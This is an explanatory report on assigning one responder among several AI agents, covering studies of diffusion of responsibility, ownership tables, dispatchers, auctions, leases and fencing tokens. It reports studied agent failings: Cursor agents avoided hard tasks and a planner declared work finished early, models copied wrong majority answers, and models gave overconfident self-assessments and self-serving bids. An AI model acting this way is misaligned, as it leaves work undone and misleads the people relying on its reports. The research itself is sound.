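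Much of the neglect also happened before any agent knew of the harm. Averaged over the models, an agent found harm in only 27% of the team runs on the sepsis task. In the other runs, no agent had seen the program fail, so none could have knowingly left the problem to a colleague. The agents at the shop all receive an alert, so they start at the last stage. The study has some evidence about that stage, but the 84% covers all three stages together.

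On the news task, the same three steps accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that could be due to chance. Agents in the teams found harm in only 7% of runs, and never on Mythos Preview. The teams recommended more misinformation mostly for other reasons.

### Telling everyone, or telling one

In one attempt to repair the teams, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any safety problem, whichever part it came from. This did not reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager. Review also failed, whether the reviewers were dedicated agents, the other coders or the manager, and even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system.

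Teams did best when the manager both wrote a document setting out what a safe program had to do and named one of the eight coders *safety lead*, responsible for the safety of the finished program and free to change any file. With both measures in place, the team matched the single agent on the sepsis task with all five models. On the news task, it came within a few points of the single agent with four of the models but remained 8 points behind with Opus 4.6.

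The table gives the average gain in safety score over the unmodified team, in percentage points, for the arrangements in the mediation analysis.

| Arrangement | Gain, sepsis task | Share of that gain linked to testing, finding and fixing | Gain, news task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 74% | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% | 1.5 |
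| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% | 12.4 |

The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Teams with a lead went back to testing the program and fixing the problems they found. The document did not change how often teams tested, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious within its own part. Effects also differed between models. With the group chat, Mythos Preview gained 54 points on the sepsis task, nearly the whole gap, while Opus 4.6 gained none.

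For the shop, the most useful comparison is between telling all eight coders that they are responsible and telling only one. Both instructions stress safety, so the lead's success on the sepsis task can't come only from reminding agents to care about it. Naming a lead probably helps because it sets one coder apart from the others. When all eight copies get the same instruction, they remain as alike as before, and each can still expect another to run the test. The study does not test this explanation directly, and the lead had wider powers as well as a title. On the news task, a lead without the document gained only 1.5 points, which could be chance.

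Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ten consultancy tasks, with teams of 11 or 12 agents. On Opus 4.1, an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the ethics score of the team's proposals above the single agent's, and a lead with a document did better still. Opus 4.7 also had a gap on some of these tasks, while the other models had smaller gaps.

All of this evidence comes from Claude models building something over many steps, with no alarm and no harm done while they worked. These coders also had a reason to hold back, because each was assigned one part of the program and models learn in training to stay within their assignments. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its task can cause harm of its own. Agents A to D are each assigned the whole shop, so they might be readier to act than the coders were, unless the company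 divides the work. If it gave A the payments and B the servers, for example, both could leave a fault between the two alone, as happened with the sepsis program. A later section describes how coding agents at the company Cursor avoided hard tasks.

The study does not count colliding responses either. A safety lead who may change any file could easily overwrite a coder's work, and this would show up in the safety scores only if it made the program less safe.

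### Agreeing with colleagues who are wrong

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) measures how models' accuracy changes when they are told that other AI systems support a wrong answer, so despite its title it does not directly test the first night's failure. Shehata and Li gave three models difficult problems and told them that up to five other systems, all fictitious, supported a particular answer, which was always wrong. With two fictitious systems, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on one set of problems and from 98% to 9% on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy also fell, to 59%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's was unaffected.

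In many cases the model worked out the right answer before giving the wrong one. In one condition, 68% of the written reasoning was valid but only 23% of the final answers were correct. This is conformity, the tendency to go along with a group. The model's colleagues had supposedly solved the problem already, and the model went wrong by copying their answer, not by leaving the work to them. Shehata and Li treat diffusion of responsibility and pressure from a majority as inseparable in their design. To separate them, an experiment would have to mention the colleagues without giving their answers, then test whether the model made less effort. Some of the failures are closer to neglect, because the model gave up on the task without adopting the false answer.

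Conformity could still hurt the shop. If B and C report that the card company caused the failed payments, A may agree even though its own figures suggest the new release did. All the agents would then share a wrong diagnosis.

### Diffusion as shared blame

The logic paper *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) defines diffusion as two or more agents being responsible for the same outcome, whether or not any of them was reluctant to act. An agent is responsible if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. Suppose the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have made the bill law by signing it, and Congress could have done so by overriding the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure and each can blame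 the other.

Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can rule out diffusion of responsibility only if it is an *elected dictatorship*, meaning that every possible course of events reaches a point where one agent alone can secure any of the possible decisions. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start. The theorem applies when agents act in turn and each knows every earlier move. It does not cover simultaneous choices, such as a majority vote by paper ballot, which avoids diffusion without a dictator. Having a dictator is not enough to prevent diffusion. In the example, Congress can pass or kill any bill whatever the President does, but the two still share responsibility for the vetoed bill.

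*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example that resembles the shop's second night. Two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both pollute. Each factory could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. Leaving C and D aside, the whole shop went down only because A and B both acted, and either could have prevented that by waiting. Diffusion of responsibility, in the formal sense, can therefore occur when agents' actions collide as well as when no agent responds.

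Responsibility for the first night's losses depends on whether the agents could have spoilt each other's repairs. If they could not, any of the four could have guaranteed working payments whatever the others did, so all four are responsible. If they could, no agent had such a guarantee, so by the definition none is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this a *responsibility gap*.

Darley and Latané, like Srinivasan and colleagues, use a behavioural notion of diffusion of responsibility, which concerns what agents tend to do. Detecting it requires comparing the same agent alone and with others. The formal notion depends only on who had the power to prevent what, so it can apply to eager teams as well as reluctant ones. Srinivasan and colleagues note that both lines of work favour giving one agent authority over the outcome, but that the theorem does not predict their results. If only A had permission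 to repair the payment servers, and no other agent could interfere, there would be no formal diffusion at the shop, but nobody would respond if A crashed.

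## Assigning the responder

Instead of restricting permission to A, the company can keep all four agents eligible and have them all follow a rule that names one responder for each incident. The rule can use a fixed table, a calculation that each agent makes for itself, a *dispatcher* (a person, program or agent that chooses the responder for the others) or an auction. Like the alphabetical rule, each of these methods can make both failures rarer at once, but each can also go wrong and leave an incident with no responder or with two.

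### Ownership tables

The simplest rule is a table that gives every kind of incident one owner and one backup. The shop's might look like this:

| Alert | Owner | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Payments failing | A | B |
| Servers overloaded | B | C |
| New release misbehaving | C | D |
| Standby site unhealthy | D | A |

When an alert arrives, each agent looks up the row. The owner starts the repair, the backup watches the owner, and the other two carry on with their work. The agents don't need to exchange messages. But the company must tell them what an owner and a backup do, because labels such as Leader and Follower, given without explanation, did not stop two copies of a model from colliding.

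A short program can check the table after each edit. It confirms that every row has exactly one owner, since a row with none leads to a missed response and a row with two leads to a collision. It also confirms that the backup is a different agent from the owner and that both have permission to make the repair. Finally, it checks that every alert the monitoring system can send has a row in the table, because a person reading the table would easily miss a missing row.

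The table above can pass all these checks and still fail at 02:00. The faulty release sets off three alerts, for failing payments, overloaded servers and the release itself. A, B and C each own one of them, so three agents start repairing the same fault. The fault can also go unrepaired if A decides that the release is causing the payment failures and leaves the fault to C, while C finds nothing wrong with the release and leaves it to B. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the risks that arise when a company's agents work together, includes this second pattern. It gives the example of a difficult contract that passes between procurement, legal and finance until it is signed, although none of them has made the necessary check. *EAIR* defines the risk but does not measure how often it occurs.

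Two additions close most of these gaps. The monitoring system can group alerts that arrive close together into one incident and apply only the highest matching row. A last row, "anything else", can assign an owner to incidents nobody foresaw. Every incident then has exactly one owner, though the owner of the last row will sometimes be assigned a fault it cannot repair.

Human teams give a rough idea of how often a first assignment is wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 90.7% of the incidents detected by automatic monitors went to the right team at the first attempt, partly because monitors name the failing service in the report's title. Of the incidents that people detected, 14.3% had to move to another team. Some incidents moved because services depend on each other, so one team could not always resolve a fault alone. If agents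 did as well as these monitors, about one incident in eleven would start with the wrong owner. An owner therefore needs a way to hand an incident on, and the agent that receives it has to confirm receipt.

### Assigned teams and self-organising teams

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared assigning work in advance with letting agents choose their own. They used teams of one to five agents, and each team's agents all ran the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). Each team had to write 20 short functions for a mathematics library, a sales analysis or a drawing program. Each project had three versions. In one, 18 of the functions were independent of each other. The other two had chains of 10 and 16 functions, in which each function needed the one before it. They ran every combination five times.

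In the first experiment, a simple program assigned the functions before the start and gave each chain to a single agent. In the second, the agents claimed functions from a shared list. The *speed-up* in the table is the time one agent needed divided by the time the team needed.

| Median result | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
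| Extra wait for the slowest member | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speed-up of 0.88 means that the self-organising teams were typically slower than one agent working alone. Their members edited the same file at the same time, rewrote each other's finished files and started on functions whose dependencies weren't ready. In the first round of one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same function, and two of them planned to round its results to different numbers of decimal places. The self-organising teams also sent more messages, many of them useless, such as those from an idle agent in one run that kept offering help and congratulating its colleague.

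If anything, the comparison overstates how well the self-organising teams performed. Only their runs exceeded the limit on the number of rounds, and the researchers repeated those runs up to twice before excluding them.

The assigned teams did worse on one measure, the time spent waiting for the slowest member. When agents chose their own work, a fast agent could take a function that a slow one had not reached, whereas assigned agents had to wait for the slow one. At the shop, the same weakness would leave an incident with a slow owner while three faster agents waited.

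The experiment supports ownership tables more directly than dispatchers, because the program assigned all the tasks before work began. But the program also had a complete list of the coming tasks and their dependencies, which no ownership table for incidents has.

### Computing the owner

Somebody has to maintain a table and update it when an agent joins or leaves. *Rendezvous hashing*, which David Thaler and Chinya Ravishankar devised in the 1990s, replaces the table with a calculation. It uses a *hash function*, which turns any input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. Each agent keeps its own list of live agents and uses the incident's number to compute a score for every agent on the list. The agent with the highest score is the responder. If all four agents use the same list, they choose the same responder without exchanging messages about the incident.

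Real systems use hash functions that scramble their inputs thoroughly, but this example uses a simpler function that is easier to check by hand. Agents A, B, C and D have the numbers 17, 29, 43 and 71. An agent's score is the remainder when the product of its number and the incident's number is divided by 101.

| Incident | A | B | C | D | Responder | Responder if B is dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
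| 4172 | 22 | 91 | 20 | 80 | B | D |
| 4173 | 39 | 19 | 63 | 50 | C | C |
| 4174 | 56 | 48 | 5 | 20 | A | A |
| 4175 | 73 | 77 | 48 | 91 | D | D |

The ranking spreads the work across the agents, whereas the alphabetical rule gives all of it to A. It also supplies a backup, since D has the second-highest score for incident 4172. If B fails, only B's incidents move to other agents. A cruder method, which divides the incident's number by the number of live agents and uses the remainder to pick a name from the list, can also move incidents away from healthy agents. With four agents live, it assigns incident 4172 to A. If B fails, it reassigns the incident to D, even though A is healthy and may be halfway through the repair.

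The method fails when agents hold different lists. Suppose B is running, but D has stopped receiving the signals that show this. For incident 4172, B scores all four agents and finds that it is the responder. D scores only A, C and D and finds that it is the responder, so both start a repair.

Suppose B has crashed, and A and C have noticed but D has not. A and C leave the incident to D, and D leaves it to B, so no agent responds even though all three healthy agents have followed the rule.

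Disagreement about which agents are alive doesn't always change who responds. If the agents disagree only about C, they all still choose B for incident 4172, because C's score is the lowest of the four. With a good hash function, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest score, so a disagreement about one agent affects about a quarter of incidents. A recorded claim, which the next section covers, can catch the collisions in those incidents.

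All the agents also need the same number for the incident. If the monitoring system numbers the payment alert 4172 and the server alert 4173, the calculation sends both B and C to the same fault. The score doesn't reflect ability, so the agents must first remove from the list any agent without permission to make the repair.

### Dispatchers

A dispatcher avoids conflicting lists because only its own list is used. It receives the alert, checks which agents are alive, free and permitted to act, picks one and tells it to start. It can also use information that a hash doesn't include, such as whether an agent is in the middle of another repair.

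Using a dispatcher also reduces the number of lines of communication. If every agent talks to every other agent, four agents need six lines and 20 agents need 190. With a dispatcher, each agent needs only one line, so the totals fall to four and 20.

The drawback of a dispatcher is that every incident has to pass through it. If the dispatcher is a language model that takes 20 seconds to make each assignment, the delay hardly matters for a single incident at the shop. But if a large outage sets off 30 separate incidents at once, the last one waits ten minutes for a responder, twice as long as the repair takes. A simple program would assign all 30 in well under a second.

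A failed dispatcher is worse than a slow one, because all four agents wait for an instruction that never comes. A dispatcher that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and those hours may well coincide with incidents if it runs on the same servers as the shop. The agents can elect a replacement, as the next section explains, but they must then be sure that the old dispatcher has stopped giving orders.

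A dispatcher can also choose badly. Ma and colleagues had a purchasing agent send a contract to one of three reviewers (a legal agent, a commercial agent or a generalist) based on each reviewer's description of its own ability. The contract contained a data storage clause that broke company policy, and only the legal agent could open the policy. The purchasing agent chose another reviewer in 149 of 240 runs, or 62%. All ten models tested as agents made this mistake, at rates from 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 92% for Mistral Large 3. The legal agent fully or partly identified the problem in 84% of its reviews, and the generalist did so in 35%.

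The generalist received 57% of the contracts, yet on average it did not overstate its ability. The dispatcher weighed confidence when it should first have checked who could open the policy. At the shop, the dispatcher should take permissions from the system's own records and choose only among the agents that have the ones needed. Removing the time pressure on the dispatcher also helped, but incidents always involve time pressure.

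Irrelevant preferences can also influence the choice. *DecisionBench* (2026), a test of how models delegate parts of a long task, found that they chose models from their own vendor 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. This bias could affect the choice in a team with models from different vendors, but it would not matter among four copies of one model.

### From equal agents to planners and workers at Cursor

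The coding-tool company Cursor tried several ways of coordinating large numbers of agents, most prominently in a project to build a web browser. Lin describes these attempts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and, at greater length, in *Towards self-driving codebases*.

The agents started with equal status and recorded in a shared file which tasks they had taken. A lock was meant to let only one agent at a time change the file. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, some failed while holding it, and some changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

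Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, but the system rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin reports that "No agent took responsibility for hard problems". The conflict check could stop two agents from taking the same task, but it gave no agent a reason to take a task they all preferred to avoid. At the shop, such a system would prevent some collisions but leave the missed response as likely as before.

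The next version separated the roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor was solely responsible for completing it and gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but the slowest worker held up everyone else, as in the assigned teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied. Cursor then merged the planner with the executor. The combined agent had too many duties, and it sometimes paused for no reason, did the workers' tasks itself or declared the project finished too early.

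In the final design, planners write no code. A main planner is responsible for the whole project and can hand parts of it to subplanners. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and reports back to the planner that created the task. According to Lin, the system ran for a week without human intervention and made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. Cursor had also tried passing every change through a single agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts. With hundreds of workers, that agent became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it.

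Lin also describes agents' responses colliding at Cursor, which for a time required the code to be free of errors before every change. One small mistake could then halt the whole system, as many agents rushed to fix it and interfered with each other's work. Cursor now tolerates a small, steady number of errors, on the assumption that another agent will soon fix each one. The shop's agents wrongly made the same assumption on the first night. Lin considers the assumption justified at Cursor because every part of the project has an owner. Errors in an experimental browser are also less urgent than failing payments.

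Cursor is describing its own product and has not published data comparing the designs. It also changed its models and instructions along the way, so the planners may explain only part of the improvement. But the result fits the safety-lead experiment, in which giving one agent responsibility worked better than giving it to all eight.

### Bidding for an incident

In an auction, the agents supply the information on which the choice depends. Most auctions among agents descend from the *Contract Net protocol*, which Smith introduced in 1980. Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues (2025), in *COALESCE*, summarise its steps. A manager announces a task, contractors send in bids, the manager picks a winner, and the winner does the work and reports back. At the shop, the manager could be the program that sends out alerts:

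1. At 02:00:00 it announces the incident to all four agents. The announcement states the permission required, asks how many minutes the agent would need to get payments working, and sets a deadline of 02:00:30.
2. Each agent with the right permission works out its time and sends a bid.
3. At the deadline, the manager awards the incident to the lowest bidder and tells the others that they have lost.
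4. The winner confirms the award, makes the repair and reports the result.

Suppose the agents answer as follows.

| Agent | Situation at 02:00 | Bid |
|---|---|---|
| A | Busy for 4 more minutes, then a 5-minute rollback | 9 minutes |
| B | Free to start a 5-minute rollback | 5 minutes |
| C | Free, but needs 2 minutes to read up on the release first | 7 minutes |
| D | Has read access only | No bid |

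B wins and has payments working again shortly after 02:05:30. The auction adds half a minute to a five-minute repair. Rendezvous hashing would need no auction, but it might pick A, which is busy.

The protocol works only if there is one manager. If every agent that notices an incident may announce it, the four agents can open four auctions and award the incident to several winners. They would then have to break symmetry to choose a manager before they could auction the incident. Copies in the same situation will often make the same bid, so the protocol also needs a rule for breaking ties, and alphabetical order by name is enough.

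Every step can also fail. An agent that takes 40 seconds to respond misses the deadline. If the award message to B is lost, the manager records the task as assigned but B doesn't start work, so the winner has to confirm. Bhatt and colleagues note that the basic protocol handles failed tasks crudely and can clog the network in large systems. One way to reduce the traffic is to send the announcement only to agents that are likely to qualify. The original protocol also doesn't verify that a bidder can do what it offers, a weakness that *Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol (ACNBP)* (2025) aims to correct.

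In the early 2000s, the roboticists Brian Gerkey and Maja Matarić used auctions of this kind to divide work among robots. The auctioneer announced each task to the robots with the necessary equipment, and each robot calculated a bid from its own state, such as its distance from the target. The winner received the task for a limited time, which the auctioneer extended as long as the robot made progress.

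Awarding each task as it arrives can be wasteful even if all the bids are accurate. Suppose that a minute after B wins the payment incident, the database fails. B could repair it in 5 minutes, but C, the only free agent with permission, needs 20. The two repairs take 25 minutes of work in total, instead of the 12 they would have taken if C had handled the payments and B the database. The manager could not have predicted this when it made the first award, and moving B to the database now would mean abandoning an unfinished repair.

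### How well models judge their own fitness

A language model that bids "5 minutes" is making a forecast, whereas a robot can measure its distance from a target. Recent experiments suggest that such forecasts are poor. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed them doing the tasks, which included programming, research and answering hard questions. The forecasts missed by a typical factor of 2.6 for Fable 5.1, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and most were too high.

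An error that all the bidders share does not change who wins the auction. If every bid is three times too high, the fastest agent still wins. Much of Sol's error is of this kind, since its forecasts averaged about three times the real duration. Astra's forecasts averaged only 1.4 times the real duration, so most of its error was scatter, which can change who wins. Suppose two agents bid with independent errors as scattered as Astra's, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An agent that would finish in half its rival's time then loses the auction about 35% of the time. Two copies of the same agent would probably make similar errors on the same incident, which would make the ranking more reliable.

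The agent that promises the quickest repair may also be the likeliest to fail. A better award counts the expected delay:

expected time = estimated time + (1 − chance of success) × time lost if the repair fails

An overconfident agent tends to win incidents that it should leave to others. Suppose a failed repair adds 10 minutes. Agent B bids 5 minutes with a 95% chance of success, and agent C bids 7 minutes with a 99% chance. B wins because its expected time is 5.5 minutes, compared with 7.1 for C. But if B's real chance of success is only 60%, its expected time is 9 minutes, and C should have won.

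In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 programming tasks. All six solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average estimates ranged from 61% to 93%. Only the two Claude models' estimates did better than using the model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task. Gemini 3 Pro was the most confident, and in a live market with all six models, its aggressive bids won it many tasks that other models were better placed to solve.

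Confidence also adjusts too little to difficulty. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the same Gemini model faced 100 harder tasks. Before starting, it estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, but it succeeded at only 22% of the tasks. An auction depends more on whether an agent's estimates distinguish the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. Given one task of each kind, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the higher estimate to the one it would complete 62% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 64% and Gemini 53%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

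*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) likewise found every model tested overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they could do. It also studied a decision similar to whether to bid. A model received nine offers of work in sequence and could turn any of them down. It earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and was capable of about half the tasks. The models chose sensibly given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 turned down more offers and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

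These three studies of confidence used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge themselves better. A manager can also correct the bids. When Fradkin and Krishnan showed each model its record on other tasks, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from about 11 percentage points to 6. *Agora* (2026), an auction method for language-model agents, adjusts each agent's confidence before comparing bids and then subtracts a charge for price and delay. This requires an extra query to every eligible agent for each task. In an incident, the agents could answer at the same time, so the manager would wait only for the slowest answer.

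Corrections become harder if agents gain by winning. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets in which agents that kept their profits learned to shade their bids in their own favour, although the markets still solved most tasks at low cost. The shop's agents all work for one company and keep no profits, but rewarding them in training for each incident they handled could teach them to exaggerate too.

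It isn't clear that bidding chooses better than a dispatcher. Fradkin and Krishnan gave the same six models 50 tasks, once with bidding and once with a dispatcher, a seventh model call that assigned every task. The models solved 27 tasks with the dispatcher and 23 with bidding. An earlier run with the same bidding setup had solved 29, so the difference between the two methods is within the noise.

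Bidding would help the shop even less, because all four agents run on the same model and would mostly rate themselves the same. They differ at 02:00 in that A is busy and D has only read access. The alerting program can look up both facts without asking the agents for a forecast.

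## Claiming an incident

When the shop's agents use a table or a calculation to choose the responder, an agent with an outdated list can still start a second repair. A shared record of who is doing what can prevent this. A *claim* is an entry in the record stating that one agent has taken an incident, and the other agents should respect it. The company can also skip choosing a responder and let the first eligible agent to claim the incident repair it.

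Suppose the company keeps a small database with one row for each incident. An agent that wants to respond goes through five steps:

1. It reads the row. If the row names another agent or shows that the incident is over, it leaves the incident alone.
2. It writes its own name in the row, but only if there is no name there.
3. It repairs the fault.
4. It records that the repair is finished and what it changed.
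5. It removes its name.

### Checking and writing in one step

Step 2 works only if the database checks for an existing name and writes the new one in a single operation, rather than agents reading the row and writing to it separately.

| Time | Agent A | Agent B | Name in the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:01.0 | Reads the row and finds no name | | None |
| 02:00:01.2 | | Reads the row and finds no name | None |
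| 02:00:01.4 | Writes "A" | | A |
| 02:00:01.6 | | Writes "B" | B |
| 02:00:02.0 | Starts a repair | Starts a repair | B |

Both agents find the row empty, write to it, and start a repair. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes a system for agents that share data, calls this a *structural race condition*. Two agents read the same version of a record and both write to it without rereading it first, so the second write silently replaces the first.

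An *atomic* operation prevents the race because nothing else can happen between its parts. A asks the database to "write A if the row has no name", and the request succeeds. B's request, two tenths of a second later, fails, and the reply shows that A has the incident. Even if all four agents send their requests at the same instant, the database handles them one at a time and only one succeeds. This breaks the symmetry between identical agents without a random draw or any reasoning by the models.

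Step 5 needs a condition too. If A removes whatever name it finds, it may erase a claim B has made in the meantime. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) recommends deleting the entry only if it still matches what the claimant wrote.

Atomic claims on alerts don't always stop two agents from changing the same system. If the payment alert and the server alert have separate rows, A can claim one and B the other, and both can then change the standby site. To prevent this, each agent can also claim every system it is about to change. The systems need consistent names, since "standby" and "site 2" may be the same servers. *LeaseGuard* (2026), a control program for AI agents, converts every target to a standard name before looking for claims on it, and it blocks commands whose target it cannot identify. Agents that need several claims should make them in the same order. Otherwise, A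 may hold the standby site while waiting for the payment servers, B may hold the payment servers while waiting for the standby site, and neither repair will start.

### How long a claim should last

If A crashes after writing its name, the other agents will leave the incident alone until a person steps in. Some of Cursor's agents did fail while holding a lock. A claim without a time limit can cause a missed response. A *lease* is a claim that expires at a set time unless its holder renews it.

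*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep their own copies of files from a shared server. While a computer held a lease on a file, the server would not let anybody change it without that computer's approval. If the computer crashed, the others had to wait only until the lease ran out. Gray and Cheriton settled on leases of about 10 seconds. They calculated that this would cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of what it would be if computers checked with the server at every use, and that longer leases would save little more.

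The shop's four agents can renew their leases often without creating much traffic, but agents are slow. Suppose an agent renews a 60-second lease every 20 seconds, when a third of it has passed. If the agent crashes, the incident goes unattended for 40 to 60 seconds before another agent can claim it. If a healthy agent pauses for more than 40 seconds, it may lose the lease in the middle of the repair.

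The best lease length depends on how often each problem occurs and how much harm it does. Suppose that 1% of responders crash. Healthy responders pause for more than 15 seconds in 10% of incidents, more than a minute in 2%, more than five minutes in 0.1%, and never for more than half an hour. For simplicity, assume that a lease lapses only if a pause outlasts it, and that every such lapse leads to a collision that stops the shop for five minutes. An unattended incident loses a third of payments, so three seconds of it count as one second of complete stoppage.

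| Lease | Unattended after a crash | Average harm from crashes | Average harm from collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 10 to 15 seconds | under 0.1 seconds | 30 seconds | 30.0 seconds |
| 1 minute | 40 to 60 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 6 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 3 min 20 s to 5 min | 0.8 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 20 to 30 minutes | 5 seconds | None | 5.0 seconds |

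With these invented figures, the five-minute lease is the best of the four. If a collision stopped the shop for only ten seconds, the one-minute lease would be better.

The company can avoid many false lapses by having the software around the model renew the lease on a timer while the model is working. But the software would also keep renewing the lease of a model stuck in a loop, so the company would need another way to detect the loop, as a later section explains.

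Leases also rely on clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that the holder has less time than the server granted, because the grant takes time to arrive and the two clocks may disagree. If a message takes one second and the clocks may differ by two, A should treat a 60-second lease as lasting 57. If the database's clock runs fast or A's runs slow, A may keep working after the database has given the incident to B. The opposite errors only make A renew too early.

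### A responder that wakes up late

A lapsed lease lets another agent take over, but it doesn't stop the previous holder from sending commands. In this example, the agents have one-minute leases:

- At 02:00:01, B claims the incident. It decides to restart the servers, beginning with the standby site.
- At 02:00:20, B confirms that its lease is still valid. Before it can send the restart command, the machine it runs on freezes.
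- At 02:01:01, B's lease lapses, and a second later A claims the incident.
- At 02:01:30, A finds the standby site healthy and moves all customers there.
- At 02:01:50, B's machine resumes and sends the restart command.

The whole shop goes down, as it did on the second night, even though every claim was atomic and B checked its lease. Checking again right before the command would not solve the problem, because the freeze could come between the two. Kleppmann notes that HBase, a widely used database, once had this fault, and that programs sometimes pause for minutes. Commands can also be delayed on the way. In one incident at GitHub, a code-hosting site, the network held up messages for about 90 seconds.

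Kleppmann's solution is a *fencing token*, a number that rises with each new claim. Each agent attaches its number to every command, and the system that receives the commands records the highest number it has received and rejects anything lower. If B's claim has the number 33 and A's has 34, the system will reject a late command from B once it has received one from A.

This simple version would fail in the shop because A sends its command to the system that directs traffic, while B sends its command to the one that controls the servers. The server controller has never received the number 34, so it accepts B's restart. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes an earlier form of the token, which Google built into Chubby, the service its programs use to make claims. A server can compare a token with the latest one it has received or check it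 against Chubby's data. The second check would stop B even if A had not yet sent that server any command.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) applies fencing to AI agents and requires the fencing number to be checked where the change happens. A check by the dispatcher when it assigns the work is not enough, because the previous responder may resume work long after that. The system under repair, or a gateway that every command must pass through, has to check the number. A valid number shows only that the agent currently has the right to attempt a repair, not that the repair is sensible.

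A new number also doesn't cancel commands that have already gone through. A restart that B began before its lease lapsed would continue after A took over. For this reason, *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) never treats a new number as evidence that the previous holder did nothing. A has to find out what B has already changed before it moves any customers.

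Many systems cannot check a token. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez (2016), raised this objection when defending his locking method, Redlock, against Kleppmann's criticism. He argues that people most need locks where they have no other control over the thing they are changing, such as another company's online service or a physical object. He adds that if a system can sort out conflicting commands by itself, a weak lock will usually do. Sanfilippo is right that fencing is often unavailable, but an expiring lock is still unsafe without it because, as he accepts, a slow client can outlast its lease under any such lock.

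Systems that cannot check tokens have two partial protections. One is to delay letting others take the lock after its holder fails, which Chubby can do for up to a minute. In the example, A would have had to wait until 02:02:01. By then B's restart would have been under way, and A would have found the standby site unhealthy. But the incident would have gone another minute without a responder, and a longer freeze would still cause the collision.

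The other protection is a gateway like the broker in *LeaseGuard*, an ordinary program that examines each action an agent proposes before carrying it out. It checks whether someone else holds a lease on the target, whether the work under that lease is still healthy, and how much damage the action could do. It would let C post a notice for customers while A made a repair, but would block a restart by B unless B had special permission. The broker cannot stop commands that bypass it, and a command could still be delayed after the broker approves it.

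### The Amazon outage of October 2025

An outdated check brought down part of Amazon's cloud on 19 and 20 October 2025. The programs involved were ordinary automation, but they resembled the shop's agents because any of three copies could do the same job. Amazon Web Services (AWS) explains what happened in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is an Amazon database service that many companies and other Amazon services depend on. Their programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. The machines behind DynamoDB change constantly, so Amazon automated the updates to its DNS entries. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly made a new plan of which machines each name should lead to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, applied the plans. The copies ran independently in separate groups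 of data centres so that updates would continue if one failed.

An Enactor changed each name's entry in a single transaction, so two Enactors could not leave an entry half old and half new. Before it started on a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place. Then it worked through the names one by one, trying again whenever another Enactor was busy with the same name. This was usually quick. On 19 October it went wrong in the following way:

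1. One Enactor checked its plan, started work and ran into unusually long delays at several names.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans.
3. Another Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every name. It then started a clean-up to delete plans that were much older.
4. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it made it, but was now out of date.
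5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the live one. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main name in the region.

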